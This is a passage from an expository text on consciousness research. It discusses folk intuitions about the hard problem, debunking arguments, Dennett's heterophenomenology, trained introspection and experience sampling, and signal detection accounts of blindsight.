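| The findings about pain (58 people) | 79% | 81% |
| All, half or none of the findings (64 people) | 77% | 81% |
| The findings, described as controversial (60 people) | 57% | 47% |

Even in the third study, not everyone who denied that pain is just brain activity had the philosophers' intuition. Díaz sorted the reasons they gave. Fifteen people wrote something like "pain is more than just neural activity", and fifteen said the science was too primitive. Four people gave both reasons. The coders who checked his sorting often disagreed with it, so these numbers are rough.

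In a final study of 119 people, 41% leaned towards seeing a gap between pain and brain activity and 48% leaned against it. People who thought the research was good or complete were less likely to see a gap. People who said they valued examining their feelings were no more likely to see one. Díaz concludes that people think good science is hard to do, not that consciousness poses a hard problem. He adds that this suggests there is no hard problem.

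The first conclusion is reasonable for these participants and this wording, but the second isn't. To measure how well people were acquainted with their experience, Díaz asked whether they agreed with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential". Someone can agree with that without knowing better than other people what a stabbing pain is like, so the measure could miss any effect of experience on the intuition. People may also judge the research more harshly because they already think that pain is more than brain activity. Díaz looked for signs of this, but with the same measure.

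The phrase "fully explains" is also a problem. In a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, people thought science would have more difficulty explaining phenomena that involve subjective experience than other phenomena. But for the vast majority of items, people on average still agreed that science would one day explain them fully. Most people seem to find experience hard to explain, while the philosophers claim that an account of what the brain does would leave it out altogether.

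### Dualism without knowing it

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks people are dualists whether or not they say so. She describes intuitive dualism as a tacit tendency to treat the mind as ethereal and separate from the body. For instance, when people imagine an exact replica of someone's body, they are less inclined to think the replica would have that person's knowledge and beliefs than the person's other psychological traits. When they imagine the afterlife, they expect knowledge and beliefs to be what lasts.

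Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, tested whether this tendency explains the intuition that Mary, Jackson's imaginary colour scientist, gains something important when she first sees red. Berent reasoned that if people are impressed by Mary's new experience because it seems non-physical, they shouldn't expect it to register in her brain. In one experiment with 57 people, those who read about Mary rated seeing red as transformative and thought it more likely to show up in a brain scan than her earlier knowledge. In another, 29 people compared a rose that appeared too briefly for Mary to notice with one she saw consciously, and expected the conscious experience to show up more in the scan. The more transformative they thought it was, the more they expected it to show up (a correlation of .51).

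In a later commentary, *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, Berent (2024) contrasts this result with how people think about zombies. When people imagine a zombie, consciousness seems separate from the body, but when they think about Mary, it seems to belong to the body. Consciousness itself doesn't change from one story to the other, so Berent argues that neither intuition can be trusted to show what consciousness is, and that both come from psychological biases.

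A philosophical dualist would also expect Mary's brain to change when she sees red. Chalmers accepts that experience goes with brain activity but doubts that the activity is all there is to it. Berent acknowledges that her predictions go beyond anything Chalmers claimed. Someone can consistently think both that Mary's scan would look different and that no scan could show what she had learned, so the two stories conflict less sharply than Berent suggests.

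Díaz's finding that most people accept that pain is brain activity still seems to conflict with Berent's view that people are naturally dualists. In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) report results that might reconcile the two. They showed people a word along with a pair of labels, such as "mind" and "airy", and timed how quickly people could say whether the word belonged under either. People responded faster and more accurately to words for the mind when the other label was "airy" than when it was "solid". Words for parts of the body showed the opposite pattern. In one experiment, 28 of the 80 people rejected both dualism and the afterlife on a questionnaire, but they still associated the mind with airiness.

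Perhaps Díaz's participants expressed a considered opinion and Berent's tests detected an underlying habit of thought, though associating two words isn't the same as holding a belief. A person can think of thoughts as more like air than like bricks because nobody can pick them up, without supposing that they exist independently of the brain. Also, the words for the mind in the first two experiments were about knowledge, beliefs and emotions, not pains or colours. People may well be tacit dualists about the mind in general and have no particular view about phenomenal consciousness.

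These studies used small samples, mostly of online workers or students, and the answers changed with the wording. They are enough to show that philosophers can't assume everyone shares their intuitions, but not that ordinary people have the opposite ones. Someone who agrees with a sentence about the insula may never have considered what is supposed to be puzzling about consciousness.

### Why people say that consciousness is puzzling

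Chalmers uses the term "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. People say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", and such remarks are behaviour. If neuroscientists can explain the rest of human behaviour by its mechanisms, they should be able to explain these remarks too. In principle, then, the meta-problem is one of the "easy" problems.

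Chalmers wants an explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling that doesn't mention consciousness itself. This rules out the answer that consciousness is puzzling and people have noticed. A better starting point is that any intelligent system needs some model of its own internal states, and that such a model might leave out how those states work. But Chalmers points out that this can't be the whole answer, because people also keep track of their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and hardly anyone is baffled by having them. A good solution has to explain why pains and colours seem so much stranger than beliefs, and why some people don't find them strange at all.

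Realists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness exists, and illusionists can both study this question. But White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that studying it will bring them closer together, because each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain what people say in its own way. A dualist might say that non-physical experience helps cause people's puzzlement, while an illusionist might attribute it to a misleading self-model. White thinks we have no way to tell which explanation is correct.

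### The debunking argument

Suppose that someone does find an explanation of people's intuitions that leaves consciousness out. Chalmers thinks that the best arguments for illusionism start from there. Put simply, the argument runs:

1. Some correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If the correct explanation of a belief is independent of what the belief is about, the belief isn't justified.
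3. So people's beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

The first premise is an expectation about where brain science is heading. The second is a general principle, which critics of religion use when they argue that people would believe in gods whether or not there were any. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees illustrates the idea. The room may happen to be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no evidence that it is. The same point can be put in terms of odds:

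odds after the intuition = odds before × (chance of the intuition if it is true ÷ chance of the intuition if it is false).

If people would have the intuition whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The intuition could still be true, but the fact that people have it is no evidence that it is.

Illusionists argue that if a physical mechanism explains why experience seems to have special non-physical qualities, there is no need to suppose that those qualities exist, and so there is no hard problem left to solve.

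What a debunking argument achieves depends on which belief it debunks. Many physicalists would gladly debunk the intuition that experience can't be physical while keeping the belief that people have experiences. Chalmers thinks this leaves the hard problem untouched, because it doesn't explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. To dissolve the problem, an illusionist has to debunk the belief that there is something it is like to be us, and people are much less willing to give up that belief.

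Chalmers, who is a realist, offers several replies. One is that experience is itself part of some beliefs about experience, as in his account of direct phenomenal concepts, so a complete explanation of those beliefs must include it. Another is that acquaintance with an experience justifies a person's belief that she is having it, whatever caused the belief. Neither reply gives much support to the intuition that experience can't be physical, since people aren't acquainted with what experience could or couldn't be.

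His most general reply concerns the word "independent". A neuroscientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing her brain, without mentioning the table. The same brain activity could even occur with no table there. But if the table caused the activity, her belief is well founded. So the explanation has to show that consciousness plays no part in producing or making up the belief, not just leave consciousness unmentioned, and a solution to the meta-problem might not show that.

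This is a good reply, but it is harder for philosophers to use if they also believe zombies are possible. A zombie's brain would go through the same processes as ours, so a zombie would say consciousness is mysterious and reject illusionism just as firmly. If those processes can run without consciousness, it looks like luck that our intuitions are right when the zombie's are wrong. Chalmers admits to some discomfort about this, and thinks realists should look for a view on which consciousness itself carries out the processes that produce the intuitions, ideally one on which nothing else could carry them out.

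For now, the debunking argument is conditional. There is no agreed explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, so nobody knows whether consciousness will have a role in it. But the possibility that it won't poses some challenge to anyone who offers the intuition as evidence, because she needs a reason to think she wouldn't have had the intuition anyway.

### When every theory sounds absurd

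Dennett has complained that philosophers reject a theory when it leads to a counterintuitive conclusion. This resembles a *reductio ad absurdum*, which disproves an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. But unlike a contradiction, a counterintuitive conclusion can be true. For example, the Earth moves, though people once found that counterintuitive.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, calls a view *bizarre* if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put the belief into words. He argues that every theory of mind becomes bizarre once its supporters work out the details. If he is right, a philosopher who rejects theories for being bizarre will have to reject every theory of mind.

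His main example is pain. If a materialist says that pain is a particular state of the human brain, then a Martian with a hydraulic brain couldn't feel pain, even if it screamed. If she says instead that pain is whatever state plays a certain role between injury and reaction, then a huge contraption of beer cans and windmills could be in pain if it had the right organisation. That definition would also imply that a person whose pain had odd causes and effects, such as finger-snapping and an urge to do mathematics, wouldn't count as being in pain.

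The philosopher David Lewis suggested that pain is the state that normally plays this role in the creature's own population. On this view, whether someone is in pain depends on who else is in her population. In what Schwitzgebel calls a strange form of anaesthesia, a distant massacre could end her pain by changing what is normal in that population, without physically affecting her.

Schwitzgebel also asks why materialists don't think the United States is conscious. It takes in and stores information, monitors itself and responds to threats in a coordinated way, the sorts of things materialists usually say minds do. A materialist could add a rule to exclude countries, but he thinks any such rule will have strange consequences too. He regards it as an open possibility that the United States is conscious, but doesn't conclude that it is.

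Schwitzgebel makes the same claim about dualism, idealism and the compromises between them. One possible explanation is that common sense contradicts itself, so no consistent theory could respect all of it. Another is that a commonsense theory exists but nobody has found it yet. He considers the second wishful thinking, but his evidence is largely his own reading of the history of philosophy, which can't rule it out.

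Most of Díaz's participants agreed that pain is just activity in one named brain region, the insula. This complicates Schwitzgebel's claim that people resist materialism more strongly when a theorist names a particular process. Schwitzgebel says, for example, that popular audiences vigorously resisted Francis Crick's proposal about synchronised oscillations in the brain. Díaz's participants might have been less willing to agree if he had asked whether a Martian without an insula could feel pain. Answering yes to both questions would have shown the kind of inconsistency that Schwitzgebel attributes to common sense.

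### What to do with the intuitions

Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, attribute to David Rosenthal the view that philosophers could stop using intuitions about consciousness altogether. Doing so consistently would be difficult. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* argues that the science of consciousness depends on intuitions about how experience relates to what people can do. If a woman can reach for a cup and describe its colour, we assume she consciously sees it. Researchers rely on the same intuition when they treat reports or correct answers as measures of consciousness. Without it, they would have no reason to think they were measuring consciousness.

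Sękowski and Rorot also discuss treating intuitions as ordinary beliefs, which can serve as common ground at the start of an argument but have no special authority. They object that Chalmers's programme is less neutral than it looks, because philosophers' views of what intuitions are largely determine their conclusions. Someone who regards intuitions as mere opinions has little reason to think that the hard problem is special, while someone who regards them as a source of insight is already close to accepting realism. They slightly overstate the problem, since a person can start by treating her intuitions as ordinary beliefs and then discover that some have better support than others.

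Schwitzgebel doesn't want to abandon common sense either, because he thinks philosophers have no clearly better tool. He treats it as a starting point that people should give up only with good reason. On this approach, a bizarre consequence counts against a theory without refuting it, and it counts for less if rival theories have equally bizarre consequences. For example, a critic of IIT can fairly ask for strong evidence that some non-living systems could be conscious, but she should also check what her own theory implies about Martians and beer cans.

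The intuitions needn't all carry the same weight. People can test the link between seeing a cup and being able to pick it up thousands of times a day, and if they are wrong about it they will knock things over. Nobody has ever met a zombie, a being that acts exactly like a person but feels nothing, or checked whether one is possible. The intuition that zombies are possible hasn't been tested in this way, so its supporters need some other reason to think that people's intuition would be different if zombies were impossible.

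## Treating reports as data without assuming they are true

Researchers can study what people say about their experience without knowing whether to believe it. Dennett calls this approach heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience. In *Who's On First?* (2003), he says that psychologists already work this way and that he has only spelled out what they do.

### One report, step by step

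When a volunteer says that the whole screen looked sharp, nearly to its edges, a researcher following Dennett first records what she said, what was on the screen, where her eyes were pointing and any brain activity the equipment detected.

The researcher then interprets her words, asking further questions if necessary, such as whether everything looked sharp at once or each part looked sharp when she glanced at it. If she says "at once", the researcher writes down that she believes the whole screen looked sharp to her at a single moment. Dennett calls the full set of such beliefs her heterophenomenological world, and compares putting it together to reading a novel, where a reader works out what happens in the story without asking whether it is true.

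The researcher stays neutral about whether the volunteer's belief is true, which is an odd way to treat someone. Dennett illustrates this by imagining that a person runs into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. He records that the subject believes the building is on fire and asks what it is like to believe that, instead of leaving.

Finally, researchers try to explain why she has the belief. They might find that her visual system held fine detail from the whole screen at that moment, which would support her belief. Or they might find fine detail only from the small area she was looking at, and conclude that she believes the rest was sharp because each part appeared sharp as soon as she looked at it.

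If someone believes that a screen looks sharp to her, researchers still have to decide what in the brain would make that belief true. Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, doubts that any brain process could count as matching such a belief. That seems too pessimistic about sharpness, since neuroscientists can at least measure how much detail a visual area carries. But Lamme and a higher-order theorist would disagree about which brain activity makes the screen *look* sharp to her, and recording her reports without assuming they are true can't settle that disagreement.

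### Experiences or beliefs about them

The philosopher Joseph Levine objected in 1994 that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not just people's judgements about them. Dennett replies by considering cases where the two differ. If a volunteer has experiences she doesn't believe she has, she can't tell anyone about them, so Levine has no more usable data than Dennett does. If she believes in experiences she doesn't have, researchers need to explain the belief. And if she says that part of her experience is beyond words, they record that as another of her beliefs.

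This is a good answer about how to collect data, but an experience that nobody can report might still exist, and Lamme's theory implies that many do. Dennett allows for this, because he regards heterophenomenology as only the beginning of a science of consciousness. His example is masked priming, in which a word flashes on a screen and another display immediately covers it. People say they saw no word. But when asked to complete a word beginning "fri", those shown "scared" are more likely to answer "fright", and those shown "cold" are more likely to answer "frigid".

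People who report not seeing a word may have consciously seen it and forgotten it at once, or they may never have consciously seen it. They can't tell which by introspection, but Dennett thinks a theory might settle the question. If people in every other situation could pick up a certain feature only when they were conscious of it, and they picked it up here too, that would be a fairly good reason to think they had consciously seen the word and forgotten it.

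Chalmers and the psychologist Max Velmans prefer what Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which treats a report as a guide to the person's experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged them to describe an experiment that their approach allows and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that there isn't one, since each side can describe any experiment in its own terms, but said the two sides interpret the results differently.

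In the volunteer's case, Dennett and a critical phenomenologist might well reach the same conclusion. The critical phenomenologist would start by believing her, but might stop after learning how little of the visual field the eye resolves in detail. The difference between the two approaches matters more when there is no other evidence to check reports against. For example, the philosophers at Santa Cruz split over whether thinking has an experience of its own. Someone who believes people by default starts by assuming that both groups are right, and therefore that their experiences differ, while Dennett starts without assuming that either is right.

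The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that researchers aren't neutral, because they rely heavily on what people say about their experience. Dennett cites Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people judged whether two line drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most said they imagined turning one of the drawings. Shepard found that the time they took rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Dennett says Shepard wouldn't have needed the experiment if he had simply believed people. That's true, but Shepard's work also fits critical phenomenology, since people's reports gave him a hypothesis he thought worth testing.

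Zahavi doubts that Dennett is neutral. Dennett says that a heterophenomenologist needn't assume that the person speaking is conscious and not a zombie, but he has also argued that there is no difference between the two. Zahavi points out that believing in beliefs while denying other mental items differs from believing in beliefs and staying neutral about the rest. Dennett could answer that the denial is part of his theory, not his method, and that someone with a richer theory can use the same records. That distinction is fair but easy to overlook, because once researchers list only beliefs as the data, a theory that explains all the beliefs can seem to explain everything.

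Velmans made a similar point in an email debate, *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology: A Dialogue with Dan Dennett*. He said that understanding data better doesn't usually make the data disappear, and that if Dennett removes the phenomena from phenomenal consciousness, it is unclear why anyone should call what remains "consciousness". Dennett compared belief in phenomenal properties to the belief that evil spirits cause disease, which he can reject without doubting that whooping cough is real. But people proposed spirits to explain the coughing, whereas Velmans thinks of experience as more like the cough. The analogy is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Dennett, because the two men disagree about whether experience is part of what needs explaining or part of a bad explanation.

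### What phenomenologists say they do

Dennett also offered his method as a replacement for phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that Edmund Husserl founded. He thinks phenomenologists relied on their own introspection and assumed that others would find the same things. He rules out only what he calls "lone-wolf autophenomenology", in which a researcher treats her own introspection as sufficient evidence. She may try an experiment on herself, but then she has to run it on other people.

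Zahavi replies that this isn't what phenomenologists do. Husserl explicitly denied that his method was introspection, and Zahavi knows of no later phenomenologist who rejected Husserl's position by appealing to better introspective evidence. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued that phenomenology is impossible because nothing could settle a dispute between someone who calls a shade the purest blue and someone who sees a hint of green in it. Zahavi says that phenomenologists don't make such claims, and that they want to know how objects can appear to anyone at all and what distinguishes, for example, perceiving a thing from imagining or remembering it.

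*Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* (2020) goes further and argues that Husserl's method guards against the errors Dennett worries about. Among other things, a phenomenologist varies an example in imagination to find out which of its features are essential, and other phenomenologists check the result. For example, besides reporting that she sees a box from one side, a phenomenologist would try to imagine seeing all of its sides at once, and ask others to try too.

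This answers the charge that phenomenologists work alone. It does less to show that they are right, because people with the same training may share a blind spot, and being unable to imagine something doesn't prove it is impossible. Phenomenologists also make claims about every possible experience, as supporters of IIT do with their axioms, and those are harder to establish than a claim about one volunteer's screen.

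In *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science*, Vallor (2008) argues that heterophenomenology is incoherent because a science gets its authority from the same kind of first-person evidence that Dennett treats as fiction. A researcher has to see the dials and hear the volunteer. Dennett could reply that the researcher relies on perceptual reports, such as "the volunteer said yes", which colleagues can check against a recording, and doesn't need an introspective description of what hearing the volunteer was like.

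### How much authority Dennett leaves people

Schwitzgebel makes the opposite complaint, that Dennett trusts people too much. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett said that people can be wrong about what is happening in them but gave them "total, dictatorial authority over the account of how it seems to you". He compared them to novelists. Arthur Conan Doyle can't be wrong about the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, because no such chair exists.

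Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, objects to Dennett's comparison of these reports to fiction, because people who describe their experience mean to state facts and may get them wrong. He compares them to a witness in court, who has the final word on her own testimony but not on what happened. Dennett also needs there to be facts about experience, because he also says that consciousness is gappy and sparse.

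Perhaps Dennett meant that the volunteer is wrong about her experience but right about what it is *like*. Schwitzgebel illustrates this reading with his five-year-old son, who saw the refrigerator light on whenever he opened the door and concluded that it was always on. The boy was wrong, but for his purposes it was *like* the light was always on. Similarly, the volunteer finds detail wherever she looks, so for her it is like having a sharp view of the whole screen. Schwitzgebel rejects this reading as a pun on "like". "What it is like" normally refers to the experience itself, not to something the experience resembles, and people can be wrong about resemblances as well.

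Dennett has also suggested that although people's reports can be false, there may be no way to correct them. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine that the only person ever to visit an island returns and describes the inside of a flower. Botanists who know very similar flowers from nearby islands might reasonably conclude that the traveller made a mistake, even if the traveller objects. Schwitzgebel thinks that Dennett himself corrects people in much the same way in his work on peripheral vision.

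Dennett replied in print that people have dictatorial authority only over the metaphors they unwittingly use to describe their experience. Schwitzgebel (2024) points out in *Flexible Pluralism about Others' Interpretation of Your Philosophical Work* that this is very little authority, since a person can call the Sun an all-penetrating eye without knowing anything special about the Sun. When the two met at a conference in 2007, Schwitzgebel suggested that Dennett's "seems" had much the same ambiguity as "appears". If so, people would have almost unchallengeable authority over their judgements about their experience but no special authority over the experience itself.

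Dennett welcomed this interpretation, though Schwitzgebel later met other philosophers with different interpretations who felt that Dennett had welcomed theirs. This one at least fits the method best, because a researcher who records that the volunteer believes the whole screen looked sharp has to trust her only about what she believes.

### Titchener's trained observers

Staying neutral about whether a report is true doesn't make the report better. If the volunteer described an experience carelessly, recording the description accurately doesn't correct it. *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (Spener, 2021) distinguishes introspective access, the capacity to be aware of one's own mind, from an introspective method, a deliberate way of using that capacity to investigate something. People might have good access and still describe their experience badly because nobody has taught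 them a method.

Early psychologists took the need for training seriously. Wilhelm Wundt, who trained Titchener, reputedly refused data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 introspections in the laboratory. Titchener wrote a training manual of about 1,600 pages. He compared an untrained introspector to an untrained assistant in a chemistry laboratory, whom no chemist would trust with a difficult measurement. *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended* (Schwitzgebel, 2004) describes his response to the worry that training creates bias. Titchener thought that beginners are already biased by ideas about the mind from tradition and language, and that trained observers are better at setting those ideas aside.

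One of Titchener's exercises uses a quirk of hearing. When two notes sound together, people can sometimes hear a fainter, lower one, called a difference tone. If the upper note has frequency *U* and the lower one *L*, its pitch is that of a note of frequency

*U* − *L*.

Titchener began with notes of 1,980 and 1,584 hertz, which give a difference tone of 396 hertz, two octaves below the lower note. Once students could hear that tone, they moved on to other intervals and to quieter and shorter notes. The instructor could check their reports by playing several real notes and asking which was closest to the tone they claimed to hear. *Difference Tone Training*, an online demonstration by Schwitzgebel, lets readers try the exercise.

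This is a good case for training because the instructor knows what pitch the students should hear. Students who only wanted to please their teacher wouldn't know which note to choose unless someone had told them or they had calculated it. But even here it isn't clear what the training does. Students may have been experiencing the tone all along without noticing it, or the training may have given them a new experience, and they would pass the test either way.

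Most of the questions that psychologists fought over had no known answers against which to check people's reports. One was whether thought can occur without images, which Cornell and Würzburg disputed. Velmans gives another example in a later paper, also called *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*. Külpe's laboratory found fewer than 12,000 different sensations and Titchener's found more than 44,435, a difference Velmans attributes largely to training. Titchener's observers at Cornell may have learned to notice differences that others missed, or to report differences that weren't there. The Gestalt psychologists similarly complained that this sort of training taught people to report small elements of sensation and overlook the whole that they ordinarily experience.

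Titchener once proposed a remedy during a dispute over how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its cause. He asked for observers with every degree of training, including some prejudiced for the method in question and some against it. He didn't usually follow this advice, and tended to favour his own observers. Schwitzgebel thinks the advice was sound, and wants consciousness research to use more trained observers alongside the untrained ones it relies on now.

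### Random beeps

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt began developing Descriptive Experience Sampling in the 1970s. Participants wear an earpiece that beeps at random, typically six times a day, while they do laundry or have lunch. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it. Within 24 hours, an interviewer spends up to an hour going through the notes with them. Participants usually repeat this for about six days. The interviewers discard the first day's samples as practice and expect participants to get better at observing their experience with each interview.

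Hurlburt tries not to suggest answers to participants. He asks what, if anything, was in their experience at the moment of the beep. Asking what they were thinking would imply that they were thinking something. If a participant mentions a mental image, he might ask whether it had borders or not, or whether she isn't sure. If she says "I'm always talking to myself", he brings her back to the moment of the beep. He also avoided sampling his own experience for about 25 years, because he was afraid of reading it into other people's.

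Some participants contradict what they first said about themselves. One participant, Donald, described his experience as mostly anxiety, but in many of his samples he was angry at his children, and he denied being angry until he saw the samples. This fits Bayne's distinction between general beliefs and direct judgements. Donald reported the anger himself, so it is hard to attribute the finding entirely to the interviewer.

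In one study, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey collected ten samples from each of 30 students. Nine students had no samples of what the researchers call sensory awareness, which means attending to a sensory quality, such as the blueness of something, for its own sake. One student had it in all ten. Five students had no feelings in any sample, while one had them in nine.

Ten samples per person isn't many, but chance is unlikely to explain such a spread. If every student had sensory awareness a quarter of the time, the probability of having none in ten samples would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. Only one or two students in 30 would then have none, and hardly anyone would have it in all ten.

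The students' reports really did differ, and Hurlburt concludes that people's inner experience also differs a great deal. Schwitzgebel's argument from disagreement would suggest instead that some of the reports are wrong. The numbers don't show which of them is right. They also don't show whether people feel their feet in their shoes all day, because an unattended feeling wouldn't count as sensory awareness, and Hurlburt accepts that people may leave things out.

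*Describing Inner Experience?* (2007) describes how Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried to make progress on their disagreement by interviewing someone together. Hurlburt believed good methods could produce faithful descriptions of experience, while Schwitzgebel expected considerable error even in the best conditions. They recruited a woman they call Melanie, who had no part in the dispute, and over six days of interviews both questioned her about what she had been experiencing when a beeper sounded.

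An optimist would say this is why people need an interviewer, who can help Melanie separate what she experienced at the beep from the story of the chair. For a pessimist, though, the interview is another source of error. Melanie has to reconstruct an instant from the day before, in front of someone who wants detail, and each day she learns more about which answers satisfy him. She may become more precise because she is observing better or because she has learned how to talk to Hurlburt. The two men didn't resolve this, and they ended the book with separate chapters on what they thought they had achieved.

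Hurlburt's findings on thought raise the question of whether preconceptions shape introspective reports. In one sampled moment, a participant called Abigail was wondering whether a friend would collect her in his car or his pickup truck, and she reported no words or images. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking, and says that many participants have it without having recognised it before. If they didn't expect to find it, their own preconceptions can't explain their reports, but the interviewer now expects it and could influence what they say. Titchener would have said that Abigail had missed some faint image, and his training would have encouraged her to keep looking for one.

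*Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (2011), by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, defends the method as scientific. Different researchers can apply it, and when two of them independently interviewed the same participants and classified their samples, they largely agreed. The results therefore probably don't depend on one interviewer's quirks. But both researchers had learned the same method, so they could have shared expectations.

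### Micro-phenomenological interviews

Hurlburt asks people what they were experiencing when the beeper went off. The French researcher Claire Petitmengin, who developed the micro-phenomenological interview from earlier work by Pierre Vermersch, asks about a particular event, such as the moment someone had an idea. The interviewer helps the person relive the event, then asks how it unfolded and what it was like at each point. When people start to explain or justify what they did, the interviewer leads them back to describing it. The questions are not supposed to suggest an answer, so "How did you know?" is better than "Did you feel it in your chest?"

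In 2013, Petitmengin and her colleagues tried this on choice blindness. They repeated the card trick with the swapped photographs, but had an expert interviewer guide people through describing some of their choices. People who had this help detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% in the original experiment.

This is better evidence than most training provides, because the experimenters knew which photograph each person had chosen. It suggests that people often miss a swap because they paid little attention to their choice, not because they could never have known about it. But the interview also gave them time to review their choice and memorize the face. They could then detect the swap by remembering the face correctly, even if they invented part of their account of how they chose it.

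Critics also worry about the closeness between interviewer and participant. In 1999, Francisco Varela and Jonathan Shear described this general kind of researcher as an "empathic resonator", who has to be familiar with the experiences the other person describes. Dennett asks whether this means that women can't study men's consciousness. He says that if researchers do need first-hand familiarity, they should be able to show this by testing whether outsiders do worse.

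He is also wary of trusting reports too much. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that its questioners didn't know they were giving. An interviewer who nods slightly when a person mentions a bodily feeling could likewise influence the person's answers without knowing it, even if the questions are neutral. A video of the interview might show the nod, but it wouldn't show whether the person had the feeling before the nod.

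Researchers could test Titchener's suggestion about prejudiced observers by randomly assigning participants to interviewers, half of whom expect to find thought without words or images and half of whom expect not to. If the two groups of participants gave increasingly different reports over the following days, the training would be instilling expectations. If their reports remained similar, that explanation would be much less likely, although both groups might still be making a mistake that everyone was already making before the first interview.

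## Checking introspective reports against other measures

If everyone misdescribes their experience in the same way, more reports will repeat the mistake. To find it, researchers have to compare the reports with something else, such as how well people perform a task or how their bodies respond. Scientists call this calibration, which means finding and correcting a measure's errors by comparing it with other measures or with a model of how it works. But no instrument detects consciousness, so when a report conflicts with another measure, researchers have to decide which to believe.

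### What can go wrong between an experience and a report

Suppose the volunteer sees the K but presses the button for "not seen". Mckilliam distinguishes errors of communication, in which a person judges her experience correctly but conveys the wrong answer, from errors of introspection, in which the judgement is wrong. If the volunteer's finger slipped, she made an error of communication, and she probably knows it.

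Random errors matter little over hundreds of trials. Michel adds in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that some habits persist in each person but cancel out across a group. He compares this to measuring a table with several faulty rulers. If some are too long and others too short, the average measurement may be about right.

Averaging reports doesn't correct errors that most people make in the same direction. For example, people tend to say they saw nothing when a stimulus is weak. The task also affects what they say. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine points out that people may call their view of a triangle clear when they only have to say whether anything appeared, but unclear when they have to tell it from a square. Michel argues in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that researchers who use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, a common way of rating how clearly one saw something, end up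 with ambiguous ratings if they don't ask whether the scale measures what it should.

Errors of introspection are harder to detect, and some experiences seem to make them likely. Uriah Kriegel's example is being "in the zone". A pianist who turns her attention to what her absorption feels like is no longer absorbed, so she has to rely on memory or guesswork.

### How the same eyesight can produce different reports

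Nartker and colleagues took their measures of sensitivity and bias from signal detection theory, which explains how two people can see equally well but report very different things. On every trial, the volunteer's visual system produces a signal whose strength varies at random, so even a blank screen occasionally produces a strong signal.

Suppose the signals an observer receives from blank screens form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a faint letter K shifts the whole curve up by 1. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two means, which here is 1. Her criterion is the level a signal must exceed for her to say "seen".

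| Criterion | Says "seen" when there is a K | Says "seen" when the screen is blank | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | −1 − (−2) = 1 |

Moving the criterion from 0.5 to 2 means she reports "seen" on 16% of the trials with a K instead of 69%, though her visual system picks up just as much as before. An experimenter who looked only at the "seen" reports might think her eyesight had got much worse.

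Now suppose the experimenter shows her two displays in a row, only one of which contains a K, and she must say which one it was. She can pick whichever produced the stronger signal, so her criterion no longer matters. The difference between two independent signals has a standard deviation of √2, so her chance of choosing correctly is the share of a bell curve below *d′*/√2 = 0.71, or about 76%. With the stricter criterion, she would deny seeing the K on 84% of the trials that had one and still pick the right display about three times in four.

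In 1898, Boris Sidis reported that people who complained they couldn't see a dim or distant stimulus still guessed its identity better than chance. This looks like perception without consciousness, and Sidis took it as evidence of a second, "subwaking" self. Detection theorists later offered a simpler explanation, that people had seen the stimulus weakly and hadn't thought the experience worth reporting. Phillips and Block call this the "problem of the criterion". They say that when someone can discriminate between things she denies seeing, researchers must always consider that she may have seen them and been cautious about saying so.

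Signal detection theory describes signals and responses, not experiences, so the simpler explanation isn't automatically right. The volunteer's visual system also produced some signal on the blank trials, and it would be odd to conclude that she faintly experienced a K on each of them.

### Two readings of blindsight

A man known to researchers as GY lost nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a road accident when he was eight. He says he has lost all the vision to his right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters make him guess which way a spot on that side is moving, he can tell, in some conditions almost perfectly. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O in the part of his visual field where he said he saw nothing. Researchers call this ability blindsight.

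Most researchers take blindsight to show that people can perceive things unconsciously and act on what they perceive. Phillips argues instead, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, that blindsight patients have weak and peculiar visual experiences and set a very strict criterion for reporting them. If the usual reading is right, good performance doesn't show that someone is conscious of what she responds to, whereas if Phillips is right, the patients' denials that they see anything mislead researchers.

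Phillips has good evidence about the criterion, which is how willing a patient is to say "yes". In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey tested a patient, whom Phillips identifies as GY, on two tasks. In one, GY said whether a target had appeared, and in the other, he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. GY's criterion differed significantly between the tasks. Phillips puts GY's bias at about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in the choice task. With moving targets, GY's sensitivity was consistent across the tasks, as one would expect if only his willingness to say "yes" had changed.

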